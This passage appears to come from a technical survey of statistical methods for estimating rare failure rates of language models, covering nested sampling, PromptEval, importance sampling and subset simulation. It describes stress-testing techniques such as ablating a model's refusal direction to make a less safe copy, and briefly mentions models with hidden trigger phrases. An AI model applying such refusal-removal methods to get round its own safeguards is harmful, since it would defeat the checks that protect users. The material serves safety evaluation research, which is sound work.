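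The evaluator can also allocate responses unevenly. Clearly mild or severe edits need few responses, but an edit near the boundary needs many because a small error in its estimated severity can move it into or out of the tail. Gordy and Juneja propose collecting a few responses to each edit, stopping if their average is well below the threshold and otherwise collecting the rest. If 1,000 edits get 5 responses each and 150 of them then get another 45, the total is 11,750 responses, compared with 50,000 if every edit gets 50. For exceedance probabilities, *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) reports that a sequential scheme reduces the squared error almost as fast as $B^{-4/5}$, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times the budget instead of eight.

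Stopping early can miss risky edits when failures are rare. An edit that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of showing no failure in five responses. If the tail boundary is near 5%, a rule that drops edits after five responses without a failure will discard most of the edits it should keep.

### Error that more questions or responses can't remove

Many evaluations combine several prompt templates with a set of questions. A template is then an edit that applies to every question. If $m$ templates each go with the same $J$ questions and each pair gets $r$ responses, the variance of the average score is

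$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{EQ}^2}{mJ} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{mJr}.$$

The four variances measure differences between templates, differences between questions, how much a template's effect depends on the question, and randomness in the responses. Repeating responses reduces only the response term, and adding questions does not reduce the template term.

Suppose the variances are 0.001, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.06. With one template, 1,000 questions and one response to each, the standard error is 0.034. With 100,000 questions it is still 0.032, because nearly all the error comes from having one template. If the evaluator can instead draw a new template and a new question for each of 1,000 responses, all four variances are divided by 1,000 and the standard error is 0.013.

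Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this kind of error in practice. He had three judge models, each with five versions of its instructions, score pairs of chatbot responses. Taking the average over all judges and versions as the true value, ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and version did reasonably well with 100 pairs but contained it only 78% of the time with 2,000. More data had narrowed the interval around the result for one arbitrary setup. (Errors that all the judges share are a separate problem, which averaging can't fix.)

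The best way to divide a budget depends on which source of variance is largest, so Messing recommends finding out with a small pilot study. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, questions accounted for most of the variance in the average score and prompt wording for only 2.7%. A plan based on the pilot therefore added questions first, then prompts once all 200 available questions were in use. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of responses. At large budgets, the plan had about half the error of a design that used every question but only one prompt.

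The 2.7% figure covers four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. One bad prompt in five could therefore reverse the conclusion, and a pilot with only a few prompts could easily miss such a prompt.

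A small variance between edits doesn't rule out a dangerous tail either. If one edit in 1,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do, the variance between edits is only about 0.001, but the worst 0.1% of edits have a severity of 1.

### Unstable rankings

Small budgets make it hard to tell which prompt is best or worst. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on five random subsets of each of two benchmarks, using three small open models. The models always chose the most probable text, so the differences between subsets came from the choice of questions. Even with 200 questions per subset, three to five different prompts ranked first across the five subsets. The overall rankings were more stable, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.91 between subsets.

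The instability was mostly among prompts with similar scores, and Du and colleagues report that they could consistently identify clearly poor prompts. This is encouraging for tail estimation if the worst edits score far below the rest. They also tried choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus a penalty for variability. This did better than choosing the highest average in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight, so the penalty helps modestly at best.

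Rankings of templates can be unreliable when there are few questions. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) tested whether compressing a model changed its accuracy. The best template also seemed to change, but this depended on one or two answers out of 50, and the confidence interval on a four-point difference was about ±18 points.

Giving promising prompts more of the budget can help. In *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026), the better of two adaptive methods beat an equal split at each of four budgets on a summarization task, but for one model the improvement was only 2% to 4%. The methods searched for good prompts, so the results are indirect evidence about finding bad ones.

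### Testing whether an edit changed anything

Before ranking edits, an evaluator may want to know whether a particular edit affects the model's responses at all. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give a test that needs only the responses:

1. Collect $k$ responses to the original input and $k$ to the edited one.
2. Convert each response to an embedding. Compute the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every original response with every edited one. With $k = 20$, this gives 190 similarities within the original group and 400 between the groups.
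3. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum.
4. Shuffle the 40 responses into two random groups of 20 and repeat the calculation many times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

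If 12 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. A difference this large would be unusual if the edit had no effect.

The test assumes that, if the edit has no effect, all 40 responses are interchangeable, which is true if they are independent draws from the same distribution. The evaluator has to shuffle the responses rather than the similarities, because similarities that share a response are correlated. Shuffling requires no new responses, so it takes little compute.

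As Rauba and colleagues explain, a large p-value means only that the test found no change in meaning that the chosen similarity measure can detect. The edit could still be harmful. If it raises the rate of harmful responses from zero to 1%, a sample of 20 responses will contain no harmful ones 82% of the time. A change of tone could cause a small p-value, so a small p-value doesn't prove that the edit is dangerous. The same shuffling procedure works for other statistics, so a safety evaluator could compare average severity instead of similarity.

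If an evaluator tests 1,000 harmless edits at a 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to have an effect. One strict correction is to require a p-value of 0.05/1,000, which requires at least 19,999 shuffles. Ten responses are too few for this, because they can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1/252. An evaluator who tests the worst-looking edit should use fresh responses, because reusing the ones that made it look worst would make the p-value too small.

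### Estimating a whole grid from a few cells

Nested sampling treats each edit separately, although similar edits often get similar scores. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) reports that if scores vary smoothly enough across scenarios (here, edits), about one trial per scenario is enough, because trials of similar scenarios also help estimate its score.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, apply a similar idea to prompt templates. Their method, PromptEval, estimates how a model's accuracy varies over a fixed set of templates without testing every template on every question. It has five steps:

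1. Arrange the templates and questions in a grid, with a row for each of the $I$ templates and a column for each of the $J$ questions. The entry $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a small share of the cells to test. Each time, pick a template with the fewest tests so far and then a question with the fewest, breaking ties at random, so that the tests are spread evenly.
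3. Fit a model in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the quality of the template, $\theta_i$, and the difficulty of the question, $\beta_j$:
$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$
4. Fill in each untested cell with its predicted probability, and average each row to estimate that template's accuracy.
5. Sort the estimated accuracies and read off the quantiles. Because high accuracy is good, the dangerous tail is the low end.

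The formula in step 3 is the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It accounts for question difficulty, so a template isn't rated poorly just because it was tested on hard questions. A template with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. In more complex versions of PromptEval, $\theta_i$ depends on features of the template, such as its embedding or the number of colons it contains, so results from one template also inform the estimates for templates with similar features.

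Some such model is necessary because noise inflates the tail of plain averages, as before. Suppose that 100 templates all have an accuracy of 60% and the evaluator tests each on five randomly chosen questions. About 9% of the templates would get at most one answer right, so plain averages would put the 5% quantile at 20% instead of 60%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks where they had results for the full grid, including 15 models with 100 templates on MMLU. Every version of PromptEval estimated the quantiles with lower average error than plain averages did, and the versions that used template features did best. They report accurate quantiles on MMLU using only as many evaluations as it takes to test two to four templates in full, or 2% to 4% of the cells. About 200 cells, roughly 1% of the grid, were enough for an accurate median, but extreme quantiles usually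 needed more. They also prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and questions grow, if the fitted model is correct.

A later test by Zhang and colleagues was less favorable. They used the basic Rasch version to estimate the best prompt's score on difficult math questions. With 5% of the cells, the estimates were 8 to 9 points below their reference on average, and about 10 points below the best prompt's score on the full grid. These errors are large, since most of the models scored under 40%. Smoothing away the differences between prompts can't fully explain them, because the estimates for the best prompt were well below even the typical prompt's score. The fit seems to have underestimated accuracy overall. With 20% of the cells, the results were close to those from the full grid. PromptEval wasn't designed for prompts already selected by a search,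 as these were, but the errors are still a good reason to test a few templates in full and compare their scores with the predictions.

### When smoothing hides a failure

The Rasch model gives each template one quality score for all questions, so it can't represent a template that works well in general but fails on a particular kind of question. Suppose a template fails on the 20 questions out of 1,000 that contain computer code. A test of 5% of the cells tries it on 50 questions, only one of which is likely to contain code. The model will fit that failure as random error and predict ordinary accuracy on the other 19. Such failures are common, since Kelly and colleagues found that failures cluster on particular variants of particular questions.

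Sharing information between templates can also hide a template that fails on every question. If a template's predicted quality depends only on its features, a template that resembles the others will get a similar prediction even if a missing instruction ruins its responses. The basic version, with a separate quality for each template, can detect this after enough tests, but two failures are weak evidence because a template with 60% accuracy gets both answers wrong 16% of the time.

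Smoothing therefore tends to make the tail look too mild, while noise in separate averages makes it look too severe. Even an accurate quantile from PromptEval describes a template's average over many questions, so one catastrophic response among 1,000 hardly affects it. To estimate the tail for a single dangerous request, the evaluator should score edits of that request separately and use the fitted model only to decide where to look. The evaluator should first repeat the cells where the observed response was much worse than predicted, because an isolated failure would show up there. Some of the budget should also go to randomly drawn cells, in case the model is wrong about where failures occur.

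## Drawing more samples where failures are likely

With plain sampling, almost every edit drawn passes. An evaluator who has some idea which edits cause failures can draw those edits more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This method is called importance sampling, and the distribution the evaluator draws from is called the proposal. A good proposal can cut the number of draws needed several hundredfold, but if the proposal is partly wrong, the estimate can look precise and be far too low.

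### The weighted estimate

Assume for now that the model always gives the same response to the same edit. Let $f(e)$ be 1 if edit $e$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $g(e)$ be its probability under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $g(e)$ doesn't change the failure rate:

$$p = \sum_e \pi(e)\, f(e) = \sum_e g(e)\,\frac{\pi(e)}{g(e)}\, f(e).$$

The right-hand side is the average of $w(e)f(e)$ over draws from the proposal, where $w(e) = \pi(e)/g(e)$ is the edit's weight. An edit that comes up 100 times too often gets a weight of 1/100. The evaluator draws $n$ edits from the proposal and reports

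$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(e_i)\, f(e_i).$$

The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives every failing edit some probability, because each term then averages $p$. If the proposal gives any failing edit zero probability, the estimate is too low on average, however many samples are drawn.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_e \frac{\pi(e)^2 f(e)}{g(e)} - p^2\right).$$

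The estimate's variance is large when some failing edit is much less likely under the proposal than under the edit distribution. The ideal proposal is $g(e) = \pi(e)f(e)/p$, which draws only failing edits, in their natural proportions. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single draw gives $p$ exactly. The evaluator would already have to know $p$ and every failing edit to build this proposal, but can try to approximate it. If edit $e$ fails only some of the time, with probability $r(e)$, the best proposal is proportional to $\pi(e)\sqrt{r(e)}$, and some variance always remains.

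To estimate the tail mean, the evaluator puts the same weights into the formula for plain sampling and minimizes $t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i w(e_i)(s(e_i)-t)_+$ over $t$. In large samples, the best proposal draws each edit with probability proportional to $\pi(e)$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the quantile.

### One failure among 10,000 edits

Suppose a request has 10,000 equally likely edits and exactly one fails, so $p = 0.0001$. The evaluator suspects ten edits, perhaps because similar ones made an earlier model fail, and the failing edit is one of them. The proposal puts half its probability on the ten suspects and half on the other 9,990 edits.

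| | Each suspect | Each other edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the edit distribution | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.05 | 0.00005005 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |

One draw in 20 selects the failing edit and contributes 0.002, so the average per draw is 0.0001. The variance of a single draw is $0.05 \times 0.002^2 - 0.0001^2 = 1.9 \times 10^{-7}$, or 19 times $p^2$. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes $19/0.1^2 = 1{,}900$ draws, compared with about a million for plain sampling. If the failing edit weren't among the suspects, the evaluator would need about two million draws, twice as many as with plain sampling.

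*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a general rule that estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly $e^D$ draws, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the proposal matches the distribution of failing edits. Here $D = \ln 20$, so the rule gives 20 draws, the average number needed to hit the failing edit once. The rule works only if the failing edits have similar weights, and applying it requires knowing which edits fail.

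### A second failure that the proposal neglects

Suppose that one of the other 9,990 edits also fails, which doubles the true rate to 0.0002. The evaluator doesn't know this and makes the same 1,900 draws. Each draw has about a one in 20,000 chance of hitting the second failing edit, so 91% of runs miss it. In those runs, the evaluator finds about 95 failures, all on the same suspect, and estimates a rate of about 0.0001, half the true value. The standard error computed from the sample is 10% of the estimate, and the 95% interval is 0.00008 to 0.00012.

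A run that samples the second failing edit once adds $1.998/1{,}900 = 0.00105$ to its estimate, bringing it to about 0.00115, nearly six times the true rate. The low and high estimates average out to the true rate of 0.0002, so the method is still unbiased. But an evaluator usually makes only one run, which will probably give a low estimate. A second run is a weak check, because 83% of the time both runs miss the second failing edit and their estimates agree closely.

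Because of the neglected edit, the proposal now needs about 500,000 draws to reach a 10% error, the same as plain sampling. An evaluator can show the uncertainty more accurately by analyzing the suspects and the other edits separately. About 950 of the draws came from outside the suspects and none failed, which rules out only failure rates above 0.32% among those edits, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is more than 30 times the reported estimate.

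### What the usual checks detect

Evaluators often judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is based on the ratio of two variances. It is the number of plain draws that would give the same variance as the weighted sample. Because this usually can't be computed, most software uses an approximation that needs only the weights:

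$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The approximation is good at detecting a few dominant weights. If one of 1,000 draws has a weight of 500 and the rest have weights of 0.5, it gives an effective sample size of about 4. But Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that its derivation drops all dependence on the quantity being estimated. In the example, the approximation gives the same answer whichever edits fail:

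| Failing edits | Actual effective sample size of 1,900 draws | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| One suspect | 999,900 | 952 |
| One suspect and one other edit | 1,900 | 952 |
| One other edit | 951 | 952 |

The approximation can't exceed the number of draws, so it can't show that a proposal beats plain sampling. It also can't fall below 1, so it can't reveal an infinite variance, as Elvira and colleagues point out.

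Applying the formula to the failing draws alone is more informative. A run that samples the second failure has an effective sample size of 1.2 among its failing draws, which clearly shows that one draw dominates the estimate. But a run that misses it has about 95 failing draws with identical weights, so its effective sample size is 95, which looks perfect. The missed failure can't be detected from the weights of the failures that were found.

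Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result about the estimated variance. For any tolerance, the estimated variance is likely to fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters more in theory than in practice. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and accepting the sample if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the example with two failures, the share is about 0.1%, so the sample would pass this check. They also give a similar counterexample, in which one rarely drawn point has half the probability.

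Some evaluators reduce large weights to make the estimate more stable. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes such transformations as a response to the heavy right tail that weights have when the proposal fits badly. The simplest is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Clipping at 0.1 in the two-failure example reduces the typical (root mean square) error from 162% of the true rate to 48%, but it makes nearly every estimate too low. The average estimate falls from 0.0002 to 0.000105, and a run that finds the second failure gives only 0.00015. Clipping can never raise an estimated failure rate, so a safety evaluator who clips should also report the unclipped estimate.

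A safer method is defensive mixing, in which the evaluator draws from the original edit distribution with probability $\lambda$ and from the chosen proposal otherwise. No weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, so the variance can't be much more than $1/\lambda$ times that of plain sampling. The proposal in the example is almost a mixture of this kind with $\lambda = 0.5$, which is why it did no worse than plain sampling despite the neglected failure. Mixing limits the damage from a bad proposal but doesn't help the evaluator detect one.

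### Rare outputs from very small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. It used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, Python code and English words, each of which draws tokens (fragments of text) independently. The rare event was the model's top choice for the next token being a particular target token. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose up to 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

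Both of their importance samplers use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the model's score for the target:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling adjusts each position in the input separately. It makes a token more likely if it raises the target's score on average.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

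The same paper also tests two methods that don't need to find a failing input. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a formula based on the bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses it to estimate the chance that the gap is zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is right only if the two parts are independent.

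| Method | Average loss, one layer | Average loss, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.48 |

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A method whose estimates were always 3.8 times too low, or always 11 times too high, would have a loss of 1.48, so even the best method was inaccurate. The losses also make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. An evaluator who doesn't know any true probabilities can't make this correction.

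Importance sampling performed best in these tests, but Wu and Hilton argue that it must fail when failing inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A safety evaluator would face a similar problem with a model that has a hidden trigger phrase. Any method of searching for bad inputs can supply a proposal, provided the evaluator can calculate how likely the search was to produce each input, so an attack can be used to estimate how common failures are as well as to show that they exist.

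### Parameterized questions

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the error rates of three models on school math problems: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems came from nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions made by changing names and numbers. For each question, the researchers took a majority vote over several answers, up to 24, and counted ties as failures. Voting removes many random slips and leaves the questions that a model consistently gets wrong.

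These failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues found such values automatically with the cross-entropy method, which moves a proposal towards the ideal one in rounds:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw questions from the proposal and keep the ones the model gets wrong.
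3. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of these failures that has each value.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares and return to step 2, for ten rounds in total.
5. Mix the result with the original distribution, using a $\lambda$ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and compute the weighted estimate.

The method needed up to 156 times fewer questions than plain sampling for the same precision. The largest gain was for Gemini on a template where nearly all the failures involved multiplying 35 by 43, which occurs in one in 540 of the template's questions. With the largest number of votes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the median gain over 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of 4.6. The method gave no gain for Gemini on another template, where it failed 2.6% of the time, because those failures were spread over many values.

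Even when failures are strongly concentrated, the gain can be modest. The fraction in gpt-oss-20b's template has 31 possible values, and 82% of failures occur when it is 2/7. A proposal that favors 2/7 but leaves everything else unchanged could reduce the number of draws by a factor of three at most, because the other 18% of failures are spread over the remaining 97% of questions. Kim and colleagues achieved gains of 4.5 to 5.4 on this template with 24 votes by also adjusting the other blanks.

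The study shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in reliability. With 16 votes, the estimated error rates on one template were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. The lowest nonzero error rate it measured was 0.017%, compared with 0.001% for "five nines" (99.999%) accuracy. For combinations with no observed failures, it could give only an upper bound on the error rate.

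The reported gains are probably larger than a new evaluation would achieve. They come from settings that Kim and colleagues picked afterwards as the best of those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of 100 trials. To know the true rate, they first had to collect 16 to 40 answers to every question, and they simulated the sampling by drawing from these stored answers. They also counted each majority vote as one inference, although a vote of 16 takes 16 responses. The method may work less well without voting, which matters because most users see a single response.

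### Responses from an altered model

An evaluator can also keep the input fixed and apply importance sampling to the responses. Angell and colleagues do this by drawing responses from a less safe copy of the model. They score each harmful response $x$ as $P(x)/Q(x)$ and each harmless one as zero, where $P(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the copy does.

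The difference between the model's average internal activity on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction produces a copy that refuses less often. The copy must not differ too much from the original, because a response's weight is a product with one factor for each token. If the original gives each token 95% of the probability that the copy does, the weight after 200 tokens is only 0.000035. Small differences between responses therefore produce very large differences in weight.

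Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. They can have the copy write only the beginning of a response and the original finish it, which makes every factor after the switch exactly 1. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. This keeps each factor below a limit, but the limit on the whole product grows exponentially with length, so it is weaker than the limit from mixing whole edits. They tune the amount of steering, the switching point and the mixture on 10% of the requests with a version of the cross-entropy method, then use the same settings for every request to that model.

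They tested five models on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, comparing estimates from the copy with ordinary estimates from 10,000 responses per request. The two generally agreed, although the estimates from the copy used 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also tested two models on leading questions that invite flattery or made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behavior was rarer.

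The agreement supports the method only for probabilities that 10,000 responses can measure. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful response among the 10,000, which excluded 73% of requests for Phi-4. Even an estimate of 0.001 from 10,000 ordinary responses has a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some published estimates are far smaller. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated harm probability is $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$, or one response in 200 billion. Finding no harmful response among 10,000 ordinary ones would only rule out probabilities above 0.03%, which is 60 million times higher.

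Such a tiny estimate could be right, but it could also mean that the sample missed a kind of harmful response. The copy might usually comply in a style that the original would almost never use, and rarely in another style that the original does use. The weights would then all be tiny, and the estimate would miss most of the risk. The safest reading of $10^{-12}$ is that the original is very unlikely to give the kinds of harmful response found in the sample. Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment uses the same estimator, so the same caution applies to its very low starting probabilities.

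The method can replace many of the repeated responses in nested sampling. The evaluator draws edits in the usual way and uses the altered copy to estimate each edit's failure probability. The evaluator could also draw the edits from a proposal distribution, and would then multiply the two weights.

### Choosing which steps to repeat

Tail-Influence Sampling, which Bourigault and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the tail mean of systems that call a model several times, for example to draft an answer and then review it. It divides the budget between these steps and doesn't reweight individual runs. Instead, it estimates the outcome probabilities of each step separately and combines them into a distribution for the whole system:

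1. Query every step equally often in a small pilot, and estimate how likely each outcome is.
2. Work backwards from the last step to estimate the distribution of final scores and the boundary of the tail.
3. For each pilot outcome, calculate how much it would move the estimated tail mean. The standard deviation of these effects, $\sigma_j$, is the influence of step $j$.
4. Give each step a share of the remaining queries proportional to $\sigma_j$, after reserving a small equal share for all steps.
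5. Estimate the tail mean from the new queries alone.

With $n_j$ queries to step $j$, the variance is approximately $\sum_j \sigma_j^2/n_j$, which for a fixed total number of queries is lowest when $n_j$ is proportional to $\sigma_j$. If only one of ten steps affects the tail, splitting the queries equally gives ten times the variance of the best split.

The pilot can miss a rare but severe outcome, and the step responsible then seems to have no influence and gets few further queries. In simulations with ten steps, the method's mean squared error was 16% to 22% of an equal split's when only one step mattered, but 4.3 to 5.4 times an equal split's when all ten mattered equally. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend an anchored version, which averages the pilot-based shares of queries with shares based on how often the system reaches each step.

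They tested it on systems in which a model reviews its own answers to 50 exam questions over six calls. The plain method did worse than an equal split for two of six models. The anchored version had 6% to 9% of the equal split's squared error at the largest budget and was the most accurate method for five of the six. The anchored version also beat an equal split on financial questions, but a similar scheme aimed at the ordinary mean did as well or better. Failures on those questions were so rare that the tail mean was the ordinary mean rescaled, as discussed under plain sampling. All these tests drew from stored model responses, so they didn't measure the cost of running the systems.

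The same principle applies to families of edits. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator should sample each family in proportion to its probability times the standard deviation of its failures. Suppose, as before, that typos make up 90% of inputs, paraphrases 9% and translations 1%, with failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The best split is about 70%, 22% and 8%, which needs roughly 40% fewer draws than plain sampling. The saving is modest, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess which individual edits fail.

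### A reported improvement on importance sampling

Pernice and Aranguri describe an alternative, Logit Path Extrapolation, in their 2026 forum report *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response). The method blends a model's token scores with those of a version whose refusal direction has been removed. A blend weight of 0 gives the unsafe version, and a weight of 1 gives the original model. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at weights where compliance is fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extend the line to 1. If the rates at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 were 30%, 3% and 0.3%, the prediction for the original model would be 0.03%.

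The experiments tested one model, Qwen 3 4B, starting from 200 harmful requests. Among the requests with no compliant response in 100 tries, they measured how well each method could identify those with at least one in 100,000 tries. The proposed method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and clearly beat importance sampling.

The test measured how well each method ranked requests, so a method that made every probability ten times too high would get the same score as one that was exactly right. The new method also beat only a poor version of importance sampling that drew every response from the fully altered model. This produces extreme weights, which Angell and colleagues' tuning is meant to avoid. The report therefore doesn't show that the new method estimates probabilities better than well-tuned importance sampling.

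The straight line is also an empirical pattern, so if the true curve bends near the original model, the prediction will be wrong however many responses the evaluator collects. Still, the idea is promising for quickly finding requests that deserve more testing. The partly blended models might also make good proposals, since the evaluator can calculate the probability of every response under them.

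### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' cross-entropy method | Responses only | Inputs built from known parts with known probabilities, and a way to detect failures |
| Wu and Hilton's importance samplers | Token scores and gradients | An input distribution with known probabilities |
| Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Final internal state and output weights | Random inputs from the distribution |
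| Angell and colleagues' altered model | Weights, and token probabilities from both versions | A judge for harmful responses |
| Tail-Influence Sampling | Responses only | The ability to restart the system from any chosen step |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Token scores from both versions at every step | A less safe version of the model |

An outside evaluator who can only send requests to a commercial model can choose only inputs or steps. Paraphrases are still a problem, because computing the weights requires the probability of each paraphrase under both the edit distribution and the proposal. One solution is to generate a large pool of paraphrases first and define the edit distribution as a uniform draw from it. The weights are then exact, but the estimate covers only the wordings in the pool.

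## Reaching rare failures in stages

Importance sampling needs a proposal that already favors failing edits. Staged sampling starts from ordinary draws, then repeatedly keeps the most severe edits and looks for worse ones near them. If severity rises gradually on the way to a failure, this method can estimate very small probabilities with a few thousand responses. Otherwise, it can miss the failures completely.

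### The algorithm

Suppose again that the model always gives the same response to the same edit. To estimate the probability that an edit scores at least $\tau$, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw 1,000 edits from the edit distribution and score them.
2. Find the score that the worst 100 edits reach, and make it the current threshold.
3. Starting from each of those 100 edits, make small changes to produce nine more that also reach the threshold. This gives a new sample of 1,000.
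4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new sample, so that the threshold keeps rising.
5. Stop when at least 100 edits in the current sample reach $\tau$. Multiply their share of the sample by 0.1 for each threshold used so far.

If the evaluator used three thresholds and 250 of the last 1,000 edits reach $\tau$, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.25 = 0.00025$.

The multiplication is valid because the events are nested. Call the thresholds $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_m$, with $b_m = \tau$. An edit that scores at least $b_2$ also scores at least $b_1$, so $P(S \ge b_2) = P(S \ge b_1)\,P(S \ge b_2 \mid S \ge b_1)$. Applying the same rule to each later threshold gives

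$$P(S \ge \tau) = P(S \ge b_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(S \ge b_j \mid S \ge b_{j-1}).$$

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates the formula with a coin. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but each head has a probability of one half given the earlier ones. Keeping a smaller share of the samples at each stage reduces the number of stages but requires a larger sample at each one. Zuev reports that a share of 10% is close to the best compromise.

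### Why it needs graded scores and neighboring edits

If a judge only passes or fails responses, 1,000 passing edits all get the same score, and the evaluator has no way to tell which are closest to failing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many failures of AI agents are yes-or-no events, such as whether an agent deleted important data. An ideal graded score would be the probability that a partly written response ends in failure, but before the first word is written, that is the same probability the evaluator is trying to estimate.

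The evaluator also needs a way to make new edits from old ones, because otherwise the sample would shrink from 1,000 edits to 100, then 10, then 1. The usual method is the Metropolis algorithm. For the 20-word request with four wordings per word, it picks a word at random and tries another of its wordings. If all versions are equally likely, it accepts the new edit whenever the score reaches the current threshold. Otherwise it keeps the old edit and counts it again. Dropping these repeats would underrepresent edits with few acceptable neighbors.

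If the edits aren't equally likely, the algorithm accepts a qualifying edit $e'$ in place of $e$ with probability $\min(1, \pi(e')/\pi(e))$. As long as it tries $e'$ from $e$ as often as $e$ from $e'$, moves in the two directions balance, because

$$\pi(e)\min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi(e')}{\pi(e)}\right) = \min\big(\pi(e), \pi(e')\big) = \pi(e')\min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi(e)}{\pi(e')}\right).$$

A sample that starts with the right proportions therefore keeps them.

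### From earthquakes to neural networks

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced this version in 2001, under the name subset simulation, to estimate how likely earthquakes are to make buildings and bridges fail. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to multilevel splitting, which physicists were using by 1951 to study how particles pass through barriers. In one of Zuev's examples, a single run with 9,100 samples gave an estimate of $1.58 \times 10^{-10}$ for a true probability of $10^{-10}$. Plain sampling would need about a trillion draws to get a 10% error.

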